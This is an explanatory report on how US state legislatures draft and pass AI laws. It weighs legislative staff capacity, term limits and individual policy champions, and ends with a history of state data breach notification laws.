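# How US State AI Laws Depend on Individual Champions and Legislative Capacity

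## How state legislatures make law, and how to judge an AI law competent

The elected legislatures of the fifty US states write most American law on artificial intelligence, because Congress has passed no general AI statute. Their laws cover sexual deepfakes, chatbots that children talk to, software that screens job applicants and, in a few states, the safety practices of the companies that build the most capable models. Many legislators hold other jobs, have few or no staff of their own, and leave after a few terms.

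There are two competing explanations for why some states nevertheless produce workable AI laws. One is legislative capacity, meaning the staff, time, money and expertise a legislature has for writing and examining bills. The other is the champion, a legislator who drafts, negotiates and reintroduces bills on one issue over several sessions. The two may depend on each other. A determined legislator might matter most where there are the fewest staff, or might achieve little without good staff.

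### From sponsor to enforcing agency

Every bill needs a prime sponsor, the legislator formally responsible for it. The idea may come from constituents, state agencies, interest groups, lobbyists or the governor, according to the Utah Legislature's *How Ideas Become Bills, Then Law*, but the sponsor is responsible for the preparation. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Bill Checklist* advises members to learn the subject from affected parties, technical experts and agencies, settle a strategy with their staff, and tell the drafters in as much detail as possible what the bill should do. Members with a knowledgeable aide can delegate much of this, while others do it alone or accept help from whoever offers it. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer, for its article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, that the same thing happens in Congress, where lobbyists and companies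 supply the expertise the institution lacks.

Professional drafters then turn the request into statutory text. Meyer, in *How a Bill Becomes a…Bill!*, describes how Colorado's nonpartisan drafting office does this. A team leader assigns the request to an attorney, who talks to the sponsor and anyone the sponsor has authorised. The attorney may start from another state's statute or text supplied by an interested group, or write the bill from scratch. Editors check readability and citations. A senior attorney, the revisor, then checks the draft against the state and federal constitutions and case law, and for real-world "workability", though the drafter may reject the revisor's comments. Some requests contain very little detail, so a vague request for an AI bill can leave a generalist lawyer to decide what counts as AI.

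Wyoming's experience shows the value of a central legislative staff. Wyoming Public Media (2025) reported that lawyers around the state drafted bills of uneven quality before the legislature created a central staff agency in 1971.

Washington State's procedure, set out in the Washington State Legislature's *How a bill becomes a law*, is a fair guide to the next steps. The committee that receives a bill can hold hearings, amend it, write a substitute or let it die by not acting. A bill with a significant cost must also go through this process in a fiscal committee before a cut-off date. The Rules Committee then decides whether the full chamber will debate the bill. The second chamber repeats nearly all of these steps, and if the two versions differ, a conference committee may write a common text that each chamber must accept or reject as a whole. In an average year over a ten-year period,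 members introduced about 1,630 bills and 1,200 floor amendments, and about 320 bills passed.

Committee and research staff matter because most members first encounter a subject at the hearing. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *State Legislative Trends in Artificial Intelligence and Health (2023-2025)* (2026), for example, described for members what other states had tried as health-related AI bills rose from 15 in 2023 to 168 in 2025.

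Persistence matters because most bills fail. Legislators often reintroduce a bill for several years, according to the Washington Senate Republican Caucus' *How the Sausage is Made* (2026). How far a failure sets them back depends on the legislative calendar. Of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over and 21 required sponsors to reintroduce them, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker from MultiState, a firm that follows bills for clients. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a sponsor whose bill fails there waits two years to try again.

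A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who in Washington may veto the whole bill or single sections. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers in Washington but only a simple majority in Arkansas (Arkansas Senate, *How a Bill Becomes a Law*), so a veto threat is much stronger in Washington. Such threats matter most before the vote, when a sponsor must choose between trimming the bill and trying again later. In *The State of State AI*, a survey for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) found that legislators removed or narrowed the governance requirements in many important AI bills of 2025 to secure passage.

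Late in a session, an amendment can also replace a whole bill. Colorado's drafters call this a "strike-below" because it removes everything below the enacting clause. They give the new text the same full review as a new bill, while an ordinary amendment gets a single editor. California's "gut and amend" goes further and puts an unrelated subject into a bill that is already most of the way through the legislature. The legislature's lawyers may advise on whether the new matter is relevant, but the presiding officer decides and the members can overrule that decision, according to Capitol Weekly. Since voters approved Proposition 54, the final text must be online for 72 hours before a vote, according to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide. That may be enough time for staff who already know the subject, but it does little for a member who has no such staff.

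After a bill is signed, an agency or the attorney general implements it, and an agency with rule-making power can change the law's reach without a new bill. In October 2025, for example, the California Privacy Protection Agency used regulations to extend the state's privacy act to automated decision-making (Alston & Bird, 2026).

### Full-time and part-time legislatures

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves all fifty legislatures, groups them by legislators' time on the job, their pay and the size of their staff. The groups below come from NCSL's *Full- and Part-Time Legislatures* (2021), whose averages use data from 2014 and 2015.

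| Type | Number | Examples | Share of a full-time job | Average pay | Average total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 10 | California, New York, Illinois | 84% | $82,358 | 1,250 |
| Hybrid | 26 | Colorado, Connecticut, Texas, Virginia | 74% | $41,110 | 469 |
| Part-time | 14 | Utah, Montana, Wyoming | 57% | $18,449 | 160 |

Political scientists usually score the same features with the Squire index, which measures how closely a legislature resembles Congress. Squire (2017), who created the index, cites Wyoming as an example of a tight time limit, since its constitution allows 40 legislative days in odd years and 20 in even ones. Staff totals also don't distinguish members' personal staff from shared staff. In the examples in Williams's *Overview of Legislative Staff and Staffing Structures*, prepared for NCSL, members in Texas and Colorado have personal staff, while the outlines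 for Idaho, Kansas and Utah include none. A champion in Utah therefore relies on shared, nonpartisan offices for work that a champion in Texas can give to an aide.

### How many AI bills there are

MultiState counted fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. Of the 2025 bills, 145 became law. Other counts for 2025 differ widely. PYMNTS reported that an NCSL official put the totals at roughly 1,000 bills and 100 laws. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026), who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, reports that the center found 159 laws in 46 states. Gluck and colleagues counted only 210 bills, in 42 states, about 9 percent of which became law.

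NCSL's tracker held over 800 AI bills for 2026 by 20 March (Free State Foundation, *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI*, 2026). Transformer reported 1,346 bills in 48 states around mid-year. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, reported more than 1,500 by August but in only 45 states, so the two must have used different lists. Brennen counted 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The year's total will be higher, because California's legislature has since passed another batch of bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several of them by mid-September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

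Most of the disagreement comes from scope. MultiState includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Gluck and colleagues leave out criminal statutes, election rules and passing references, because they are looking for bills that create work for companies. The law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) covers selected topics in five states. Classification matters too. The *2026 State Session Recap Report* (van Erven, 2026) files each bill under its main topic, so a bill on AI in hiring is listed under employment. The rest comes from when each count was made. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counted 136 laws out of 1,136 bills in November, and MultiState's total reached 144 out of 1,208 by the end of the year.

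David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state AI bills as evidence of fifty states going in fifty directions. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) replied that only 26 of the 2025 laws directly regulated AI companies. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* has a similar count. Of its 144 laws, 28 put specific duties on private developers or users of AI, while 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 bound only public bodies, and 27 contained no mandate. The hard drafting problems are mostly in those 28 laws, which are a small sample for testing any theory about why some states do better.

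A high bill count does not indicate a capable legislature either. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) found that, across the five most common AI topics of 2025, New York's full-time legislature considered 76 bills and passed few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter.

### Five checks for a competent law

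Scholars have no agreed measure of a competent AI law. Five checks make a working standard, open to dispute at the edges:

1. Its definitions catch the systems that its authors meant to catch, and few others.
2. The people and companies it binds can carry out its duties.
3. It names an enforcer, and that enforcer has staff and money.
4. It takes effect without an emergency rewrite.
5. It survives in court and shows results.

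Legal definitions can be too narrow or too broad. California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, as the legislature passed it in 2026, would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. On its own, that wording would let an employer avoid the ban by having a manager click "approve". The bill would therefore also require employers who rely *primarily* on such a system to have a human corroborate the output and to notify the worker. A 2025 Illinois law has the opposite problem. It forbids AI therapy without a licensed professional, and Gluck and colleagues point out that this may require developers of general-purpose models to add safeguards even though they do not sell therapy.

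Whether people can carry out a duty often depends on things outside the statute. Illinois now requires yearly third-party audits of the largest AI developers, which assumes there are auditors who understand frontier models and don't depend on the companies for income. Enforcement also needs money, but funding an enforcer raises a bill's estimated cost, and in Washington State a significant cost sends the bill to a second committee, where it can die. A sponsor in a hurry therefore has a reason to assign enforcement to an existing office and leave the funding for another year.

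Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the clearest failure on the fourth check, because in May 2026 the governor signed a bill that repealed and replaced it. But a rewrite is ambiguous evidence, since it can result from bad drafting or from lobbying against a law that would have worked.

Litigation is ambiguous in the same way. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a federal task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", so even a well-drafted law may now be challenged in court for political reasons. Results are hardest to check because most of these laws are very new.

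A law can pass all five checks whether it is lenient, such as a one-line duty to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, or strict, such as a demanding audit law. Critics often mix complaints about competence with complaints about strictness. In its December survey of the year's bills, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology firms, complained of overly broad definitions, complex compliance rules and expansive liability (CCIA 2026). Overly broad definitions are a drafting fault, but how much liability AI companies should bear is a policy choice, and a legislature can competently choose more or less. The checks do favour modest laws, because a legislature that attempts little has little to get wrong. A comparison between states therefore has to account for how much each one tried to do.

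### Testing whether a law depended on one person

Suppose a state passes a law that does well on these checks, and everyone in the capitol credits one senator. Three comparisons can test whether the senator deserves that credit. The first compares the state before and after the senator arrives or leaves. If AI bills stall once the senator retires, and the staff, party control and governor stay the same, the senator probably mattered. But these seldom all stay the same, because members tend to leave at elections, when much else changes. National politics can also shift at the same time. For example, one sponsor left at the end of 2025, just as the federal government turned against state AI laws.

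Comparing similar states with and without a champion avoids the problem of timing but creates another, because legislatures that look alike pass bills at very different rates. NCSL puts Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut in the same hybrid group, yet by van Erven's count Colorado enacted 69.7 percent of the bills introduced in 2026, Virginia 51.5 percent and Connecticut 16.7 percent. The passage of an AI law is therefore less surprising in Colorado than in Connecticut, and a comparison that ignores these rates will give Colorado's sponsors too much credit.

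The remaining comparison follows one champion across several issues. A member who gets sound laws through on privacy, then on biometric data, then on AI probably has some skill that applies across issues. But the same record could come from holding a committee chair or a safe seat, which a successor might inherit. None of the three comparisons shows whether somebody else would have taken up the bill.

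A more basic difficulty is that observers usually name champions after they have won and don't profile the sponsors who lost. If a determined sponsor stood behind each of the 28 laws of 2025 that put duties on private companies, every one of those laws would have had a champion. But if another 252 equally determined sponsors had bills that died, champions would have succeeded 28 times in 280, or 10 percent of the time. That is somewhat below the 12 percent at which AI bills of all kinds became law that year, though those bills were an easier mix.

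The same legislator can also be labeled differently from one year to the next. Newsom vetoed California state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill in 2024, and an observer that winter could have classed Wiener as a failed sponsor. A year later, his second attempt, SB 53, was law. A fair test has to identify champions by their conduct, such as reintroducing a bill or negotiating it over several sessions, and count all of them, including those who lost. Legislative records make part of this possible, since they list sponsors and dead bills. They contain much less about who negotiated, so the defeated champions who are easiest to miss are those who worked mainly as negotiators.

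## Research on staff, turnover and policy entrepreneurs before AI, 1970s to 2018

For decades, political scientists have counted legislatures' staff, pay and session days, which are easier to count than negotiations. They have far less data on champions, whom they usually study as part of a broader group called policy entrepreneurs, people in or out of office who invest time and reputation in getting a policy adopted.

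### How states built up their legislatures

Until the 1960s most state legislatures met briefly, paid members poorly and employed few professional staff. Reformers then campaigned for longer sessions, permanent staff and salaries that members could live on. California acted early, in 1966, when its voters approved a constitutional revision that let the legislature meet in full session every year and set its members' pay by statute. Disputes over pay dated back three centuries. In *Full-Time and Part-Time Legislatures*, Squire (2017) quotes a 1645 order in which the Massachusetts General Court justified paying some of its members because growing public duties were costing their families money.

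Legislatures hired fastest in the 1970s and 1980s, when they also created specialized staff posts, according to NCSL, which has run a census of legislative staff since 1979. Staff numbers peaked in 1996. The 2021 census counted just over 33,000 staff, including those in Washington, D.C., and five territories, 1 percent fewer than in 2015, and 29 states reported a decline. The mix of jobs changed more than the total. The share of staff hired only for the session fell from 37 percent in 1979 to 15 percent in 2021, partly because legislatures made temporary posts permanent. Year-round employees can carry knowledge of a subject from one session to the next, so expertise may have grown somewhat even though the total stayed flat.

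New York, California and Pennsylvania together employed about 8,000 legislative staff, nearly a quarter of the national total, while Wyoming and South Dakota had fewer than 100 each. Legislatures' work kept growing as hiring stopped. Krebs and Rocca (2022), in *A Report on Legislative Professionalism for the State of New Mexico*, argued that gridlock in Congress had pushed complex questions such as health care, energy and voting rights onto the states.

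Pay varies even more than staff. In 2023 the lowest legislative salary was $100 a year and the highest $142,000, according to NCSL. In November 2024 salaries averaged $48,678 overall, $89,608 in full-time legislatures, $42,753 in hybrid ones and $21,217 in part-time ones (NCSL 2024). In the same data, West Virginia paid $20,000, a little over a third of the state's median household income, for a session of at most 60 calendar days. Wisconsin paid $57,408, about three-quarters of its median household income, and set no limit on the session. A West Virginia member who wants to spend the autumn studying a technical subject has to fit it around another job.

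### How fast members leave

About a fifth of state legislators leave at each general election. MultiState's *2025 Legislative Session Dates* estimates that the incumbent did not return in 1,451 of 7,386 seats after a recent round of elections. Of those incumbents, 1,048 had reached a term limit or decided not to run, 230 had lost a primary, and only 173 had lost in the general election.

State legislative incumbents seldom lose. In 2024, when 44 states filled 5,807 seats, 169 incumbents lost primaries and 134 lost general elections, according to Ballotpedia's *303 state legislative incumbents lost re-election campaigns in 2024*. Another 1,048 members did not run again. Term limits barred only 179 members from running that year, according to Ballotpedia's *State legislative term limits*, so most of the 1,048 probably chose to leave. A state that wants to keep experienced members may therefore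 do better to ask why they quit than to worry about elections. Low pay is one obvious possibility, though these counts don't include members' reasons.

A champion needs several sessions to pass a bill, and turnover compounds over that time. If a fifth of the members left at random at each election, only about half of the original members would remain after three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Departures aren't random, and a legislator with an unfinished bill may have a reason to stay. But the champion's allies leave too, including the committee chair who understood the bill and the colleague in the other chamber who had agreed to carry it.

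### Term limits

In 1990 voters in California, Colorado and Oklahoma adopted term limits, which cap how long a member may serve. California's measure, Proposition 140, also cut the legislature's own budget. Other states followed quickly, most of them by ballot initiative. Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* presents professionalization and term limits as moving legislatures in opposite directions, an idea he credits to earlier writers, including participants in the political debate.

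Twenty-two states have adopted legislative term limits and 16 still have them, according to *Impact of Term Limits Study Report* (Garty, Oban and Mitchell, 2026), a study for the North Dakota legislature. Courts struck down the limits in Massachusetts, Oregon, Washington and Wyoming because of how the states had enacted them, and legislators in Idaho and Utah repealed theirs. Six of the 16 states, including California and Michigan, impose a lifetime ban once a member has served the maximum in a chamber. In the others, a former member can usually run again after two years away.

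California and Michigan have term limits, but their legislatures are among the best resourced in the country and have large staffs. Montana and the Dakotas have term limits and very few legislative staff. If staff can make up for inexperienced members, term limits should do much more damage in North Dakota than in California.

North Dakota is a recent test of that idea. In 2022, 63 percent of its voters approved term limits of eight years in each chamber. Garty and colleagues report projections that the limits will affect 34 percent of sitting members in 2028 and 51 percent in 2030. The legislature responded in 2025 by approving a plan, modeled partly on Montana, to add 25 staff in the 2025–27 budget period and another 25 in 2027–29. That is a large increase for one of the smallest legislative staffs in the country. Legislators also tried to loosen the limits by proposing a constitutional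 amendment that would have let a member serve 16 years, regardless of chamber. Supporters cited the value of mentoring, and state senator Michael Dwyer told colleagues that experienced members had helped him, according to CSG Midwest's *Term-limits changes on November 2026 ballots in two Midwest states* (2025). The state supreme court kept the amendment off the ballot, News From The States (2026) reported.

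The research that Garty and colleagues reviewed, mostly from the 1990s and 2000s, describes several effects of term limits. Knowledge tends to move from the legislature to executive agencies, whose employees stay longer. Lobbyists keep their influence and sometimes gain more. Members favor quick, visible results over complicated long-term policy, and they introduce more bills, some of which duplicate one another. They also find it harder to learn whether a law worked, because they leave before the results are known. Leadership posts often change hands every two years. These effects are a problem for technical laws, which usually need correction after a year or two of use.

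This evidence warrants some caution. The North Dakota legislature commissioned the study while trying to soften its own term limits, one of the three consultants was a former state senator, and the legislators surveyed stood to lose their seats. By contrast, 84 percent of the 600 residents in a separate survey supported limits, although 40 percent wrongly thought the 2022 measure also applied to members of Congress. States with ballot initiatives also differ from states without them, so a simple comparison of states with and without term limits mixes the effect of the limits with other differences.

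Research has found no statistically significant difference in the representation of women and minorities between states with and without term limits, according to OpenStax's *State Legislative Term Limits*. Supporters had expected the limits to bring more of both groups into office.

### The Squire index

To compare all fifty states at once, political scientists need a single number, and the one they use most is the Squire index. It is the average of three ratios, each of which divides a state's figure by the figure for Congress:

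Score = (pay ratio + session-day ratio + staff-per-member ratio) ÷ 3

A legislature equal to Congress would score 1. One that pays 20 percent of a congressional salary, sits for 40 percent as many days and has 10 percent as many staff per member would score (0.20 + 0.40 + 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.23. That is close to the 2021 median of 0.235 reported in *A Squire Index Update* (Squire 2023). The mean was higher, at 0.275, because California and a few other large states scored far above the rest.

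The table gives Squire's 2021 scores for eight states that have been prominent in AI lawmaking. The fourth column shows each state's rank when the score uses only pay and staff.

| State | Score | Rank | Rank on pay and staff only | Term limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.732 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| New York | 0.699 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Illinois | 0.331 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Colorado | 0.269 | 19 | 22 | Yes |
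| Connecticut | 0.233 | 26 | 27 | No |
| Texas | 0.215 | 27 | 19 | No |
| Virginia | 0.149 | 38 | 28 | No |
| Utah | 0.101 | 46 | 42 | No |

The session figure is the weakest part of the score. Some states report the days on which the legislature met, others report calendar days, and others report only the session's opening and closing dates. Squire multiplies calendar days by five-sevenths to remove weekends, so a limit of 60 calendar days becomes about 43. But this overstates the work of a legislature that stays formally open all year and meets only occasionally. New Jersey, for example, scores 0.638 with session days and 0.220 without them. Those two scores imply a session ratio of about 1.47, which would mean that New Jersey's part-time members met for nearly 50 percent more days than Congress. Vermont, which reported many more days than usual in the pandemic year of 2020, ranks 15th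 with session days and 40th without them.

Squire defends keeping session days in the index, arguing that time spent on policy is a real part of capacity and varies greatly between states. The two versions of the index correlate at 0.81, so most states rank about the same in both. That seems a fair defense for a study of all fifty states, but it is much weaker for a comparison of two or three, where one odd figure can reverse the order.

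Changes over time need similar care, because a state's score depends on Congress as well as on the state. Members of Congress have had no raise since 2009 and the size of congressional staff has barely changed, so a state's score can rise even if the state does nothing. Bowen and Greene (2014), in *Should we measure professionalism with an index?*, proposed an alternative that drops the comparison with Congress and replaces staff numbers with spending on things other than salaries. Other scholars use total spending per legislator. These measures give similar answers when researchers compare states in a single year, but the choice of measure can change the result when they follow states over several decades.

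The scores are nonetheless very stable. States' 2021 scores correlate with their 1979 scores at 0.83. The five lowest-scoring states in 2021, New Hampshire, Wyoming, North Dakota, Montana and Utah, all had small populations, while the top five all had large ones. Capacity may therefore explain lasting differences between states such as California and Montana, but it can't explain why a state rejects a bill one year and passes nearly the same bill the next.

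The index also doesn't measure what staff know. A legislature could hire its first lawyer with experience in data protection, or lose its only one, and its score would hardly change. For a technical bill, that one lawyer may matter more than fifty additional aides who answer constituents' mail. The index omits turnover too, so a chamber of newcomers scores the same as a chamber of veterans with equal pay, staff and session days.

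Dividing staff by members can also understate the drafting help available in a large legislature, because a drafting office serves the whole legislature and a bill needs one good drafter however many members vote on it. New Hampshire has 424 legislators, more than any other state, and Utah has 104. NCSL puts both legislatures in its band of 100 to 299 staff, but New Hampshire's score on pay and staff alone is 0.006, against 0.061 for Utah. Much of that gap comes from New Hampshire's $100 salary and its many seats.

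### What better-resourced legislatures do differently

Squire's review of recent research gives some reason to think that capacity improves laws, though the studies cover many subjects and few measure quality directly. Bromley-Trujillo and Karch (2021) found that members of more professional legislatures introduce more bills on scientific questions, and Nattinger and Kaskie (2017) found that such legislatures are more inclined to adopt complex regulatory policies. Governors veto fewer of their bills, and state supreme courts examine their laws less skeptically. These last two results come closest to measuring competence, but a governor may sign a bad bill, and judges may defer to a legislature because of its reputation.

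According to Kroeger (2022), agency officials take a larger part in writing bills in less professional legislatures. This may work well when the agency knows the subject and will have to enforce the law. It works less well when no agency is responsible for the subject, as often happens with a new technology, or when the bill is meant to restrain the agency itself.

Greater capacity also has drawbacks. States with more professional legislatures rely more on budget gimmicks, and their legislators are more likely to run for higher office and to win. A strong legislature may therefore train a champion who then leaves for Congress. In more professional legislatures, the second chamber is also more likely to amend a bill rather than accept it unchanged, which gives members more chances to catch errors and opponents more chances to stop the bill.

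All of these findings are correlations, and state size makes them harder to interpret. Large states tend to have professional legislatures, and they also have more lawyers, universities, interest groups and companies. Some of the apparent effect of legislative staff may come from outsiders who testify at hearings.

### Policy entrepreneurs

The theory of policy entrepreneurs comes mainly from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on federal health and transportation policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He asked why officials take up some subjects and ignore others that seem just as pressing, and answered that three things develop largely independently. Officials become aware of problems through statistics or a disaster. Specialists develop proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The political situation changes with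 elections and public mood.

A policy is likely to pass only when problems, proposals and politics line up, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so the entrepreneur needs to have a proposal ready beforehand and attach it to the problem when the window opens. For example, a state senator whose bill on school-bus brakes has died in two sessions might already have a draft, a cost estimate and the cooperation of the bus operators from those attempts. If a serious crash then filled the news, the senator could move a finished bill within weeks, while a colleague who took an interest that day would have to start from nothing.

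In this theory, the entrepreneur can also be someone outside the legislature, such as an academic, a lobbyist, an agency official or an aggrieved parent, as long as a member will sponsor the bill. The theory also makes luck important, because two equally skilled sponsors will have very different records if a crash happens in only one of their states.

Michael Mintrom tested the idea on school choice, policies that let parents pick a publicly funded school other than the one assigned to their address. For *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation* (1997), he surveyed people involved in education policy across the states to find out where entrepreneurs were promoting school choice. He then used event history analysis, which Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry had brought into this field with a 1990 study of state lotteries. The method treats each state in each year as a separate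 observation until the state adopts the policy, so a state that adopts in the fifth year contributes four observations of "no" and one of "yes". A regression then estimates how conditions in a given year, such as an approaching election or the number of neighbors with the policy, change the probability of adoption.

Mintrom added the presence and activity of an entrepreneur to these conditions. He found that entrepreneurs made legislatures more likely to consider school choice and more likely to approve it. Testing the two steps separately was valuable because getting a proposal considered and getting it approved take different skills.

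Mintrom's survey is better evidence than a profile of a successful senator because it covered states that rejected school choice as well as states that adopted it. But he could not assign entrepreneurs to states at random. Ambitious people may go where they expect to win, and informants may remember an advocate more readily when the cause succeeded. Either would make entrepreneurs look more effective than they are. School choice was also a prominent and fairly simple idea, and the study measured whether states adopted it, not how well they drafted the laws.

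### How an entrepreneur can replace staff

In a legislature with few staff, a determined member can do much of what a policy aide would do elsewhere. The member reads other states' statutes, finds out which companies will object and why, and remembers why an exception was written two years earlier. Low pay makes this hard for most people, which favors members who are retired, wealthy or in jobs with flexible hours. Members whose profession has already taught them the subject also have an advantage.

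A legislator's own expertise can only partly replace a research office, because one person can master one or two subjects and an office can cover dozens. A member who has negotiated every clause may also be the least likely to notice that a definition is too broad. The member's knowledge is lost when they leave unless somebody writes it down. Mentoring helps only if the member finds a successor early enough, which is harder in the sixteen states with term limits.

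An entrepreneur outside the legislature can supply the same expertise to many legislators, and usually wants something in return. That expertise may be sound, and a trade association often knows better than anyone which duties its members can carry out. But a legislature without staff has nobody to identify the clauses that benefit the association.

### Borrowed text

Borrowed text can replace both the aide and the entrepreneur. Another state's statute comes with finished definitions and sometimes several years of enforcement experience. A model bill, which an outside group writes for use in many states, comes with supporting arguments and perhaps witnesses for the hearing. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) names the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council and the progressive State Innovation Exchange as national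 groups that promote partisan policies across state legislatures.

According to Squire, Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2019) found that less professional legislatures are more likely to copy bills from elsewhere. That fits the idea that members borrow what they lack the staff to write, but it doesn't show that the copied laws are worse. A small state that copies a careful statute from a large one benefits from the larger state's staff without paying for them, and companies that work in both states need to learn only one set of rules.

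Whether a borrowed bill works depends on how closely its text is tied to its home state's agencies and laws. A bill copied from California might give rule-making power to a privacy agency that the borrowing state does not have, or refer to definitions in a code that the borrowing state organizes differently. Professional drafters will catch many of these mismatches, but they can't give the sponsor the reasons for the choices in the text, which the sponsor needs when an opponent offers an amendment in committee. For example, a sponsor who doesn't know why a threshold is set at 100,000 customers is poorly prepared to explain what would go wrong at 500,000.

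Researchers who study text reuse usually compare the wording of bills by computer and score the overlap. Legal definitions recur in unrelated bills because drafters prefer language that courts have already interpreted. When two states have nearly identical laws, one may have copied the other, or both may have used the same model bill. A sponsor who borrows only an idea and has a lawyer write new text leaves little trace in the wording. High overlap is therefore good evidence of borrowing but weak evidence about who influenced whom, and it does not show how well legislators understood what they had passed.

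### Wealth, party control and neighbors

A skeptic can accept all this research and still doubt that staff or champions matter much, because states may adopt policies in response to conditions that no legislator controls. Connor and Clauset list the traits that earlier scholars linked to innovative states: wealth, dense cities, liberal ideology, region, and long or frequent legislative sessions. Only the last is a form of legislative capacity. Berry and Berry found that states were more likely to adopt a lottery when their finances were weak and when more of their neighbors already had one, and neither condition requires a champion.

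Party control could have a similar effect. A bill may fail for six years under one majority and pass in the first month of the next, and the sponsor will get credit for persistence. Neighboring states also matter because legislators learn from them, compete with them for business, and hear from companies that already comply with a neighbor's law and want the same rules in both states.

These explanations predict different patterns over time. Wealth, urbanization and staff change slowly, so they should produce steady differences between states. Party control should produce sudden changes after elections, and the influence of neighbors should grow as a policy spreads. A champion's effect should appear as a sudden change when that person arrives or leaves. Mintrom could separate an entrepreneur's effect from that of neighboring states because school choice had spread unevenly over several years.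 These effects are much harder to separate when most states adopt a policy in the same year.

Connor and Clauset tried to predict which of 170 policies that began in the states would become national policy, as 81 eventually did. Their two models used 40 yes-or-no traits, including the type of policy and whether the first states to adopt it were among the wealthiest, the most urban or those with the most professional legislatures. The better model was right 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.3 percent for guessing "no" for every policy.

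The authors asked which policies became national, not which states adopt them, and they note that the same traits may still help to predict adoption by a single state. The result therefore does not refute the skeptic, but it does weaken the common assumption that a policy has much better prospects if it starts in a rich state with a professional legislature. The number of states needed before national action was no easier to predict, averaging about 25 but spread almost evenly from one to nearly fifty.

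## Data breach, biometric and cybersecurity laws, 2002 to 2018

Between 2002 and 2018, all fifty states passed laws requiring companies to notify people when an intruder obtains their personal data. Congress never passed a general law of this kind. California's law was the first. One of its two sponsors later described how it came about, so we can see what the sponsors, their advisers and luck each contributed.

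### How California came to require breach notices

Joseph Simitian had no background in privacy when he joined the California Assembly in early 2001. He asked the speaker for a select committee on the subject and became its chair. In a talk for the symposium *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later*, Simitian (2009) recalled planning a modest bill that would make websites post a privacy policy and follow it. Less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, he called two privacy lawyers who advised him informally, Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley and Chris Kelly. Mulligan suggested adding a duty to notify people of security breaches. Simitian included the clause, which Kelly thought would at least be something to give away in negotiations.

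The bill, AB 2297, passed the Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum in a house of 80. But on April 5, 2002, hackers had broken into a state data center that held the records of about 265,000 state employees, including all 120 legislators. The state discovered the intrusion a month later and told no one for another two weeks. Steve Peace, a twenty-year veteran who chaired the Senate's privacy and budget committees, held a hearing and wanted his own bill. He and Simitian agreed to carry identical texts, each replacing the contents of an existing bill. Peace used SB 1386, and Simitian used AB 700, which had dealt with digital signatures. On the last day of the session, the Assembly accepted AB 700 unanimously and without debate. The governor signed both bills, so the same law appeared twice in California's civil code until 2008.

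Kingdon's idea of a policy window fits these events well. Simitian already had a text before the legislature when the window opened, and Peace had the seniority and staff to advance it. Simitian has an interest in how the story is told, but he credits much of the outcome to accident. Without the break-in, a clause that had narrowly passed one chamber might well have become the bargaining chip Kelly had in mind.

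Opponents were among the bill's closest readers. In June, the Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents mutual funds, wrote to Peace about a draft that required notice whenever personal data "was, or may have been, accessed by an unauthorized person". The association objected that this covered an employee who opened the wrong file, and that one breach at a fund company with 15 million shareholders would cost about $5 million in postage. The final law requires notice only when an unauthorized person has acquired unencrypted data, or the company reasonably believes so. Simitian lists other concessions to business, including cheaper forms of notice for very large breaches, a delay when police need one, and a start date of July 2003.

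The association also warned that a company that never looked for intrusions would not have to report any. That weakness remained in the law, which requires a report only after the company learns of the breach.

### How the duty reached fifty states

By the end of 2009, 45 states had breach-notice laws, according to Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft*. Montana was one of them, despite its small legislative staff. South Dakota and Alabama were the last two states to adopt such laws, a week apart in March 2018, according to McDonald Hopkins' *50 out of 50* (2018). This was a few months after a breach at the credit bureau Equifax.

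Probably few of these states had a champion like Simitian, and the law's design suggests why they could pass it without one. Its short core defines personal data and a breach and says whom to notify. A drafter in any state could copy it without creating an agency, because the attorney general enforces it or, in some states, consumers sue.

Which state's law applies also depends on where the consumer lives, wherever the breach happens. An Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data must notify the Californians, and it then has trouble explaining why it didn't notify its other affected customers. Simitian had hoped for this effect and thought it was stronger than expected. Each new state law therefore added little to what national companies already did, which probably weakened the opposition. Breaches also keep happening, so a sponsor who missed one chance to pass a bill could expect another.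 A complicated law gets fewer such chances, because its sponsor has to win over the objectors again each time.

States copied the core of these laws but varied the details. At least 25 states required notice whenever an unauthorized person had probably acquired the data, while others required it only if harm to consumers seemed likely. Maximum penalties, where states set any, ran from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida. *Key Features of New Data Breach Notification Laws* (Newman, 2018) reports that Alabama gave companies 45 days to notify and South Dakota gave them 60. Companies with customers nationwide have to track these differences, so businesses pressed for a single national law.

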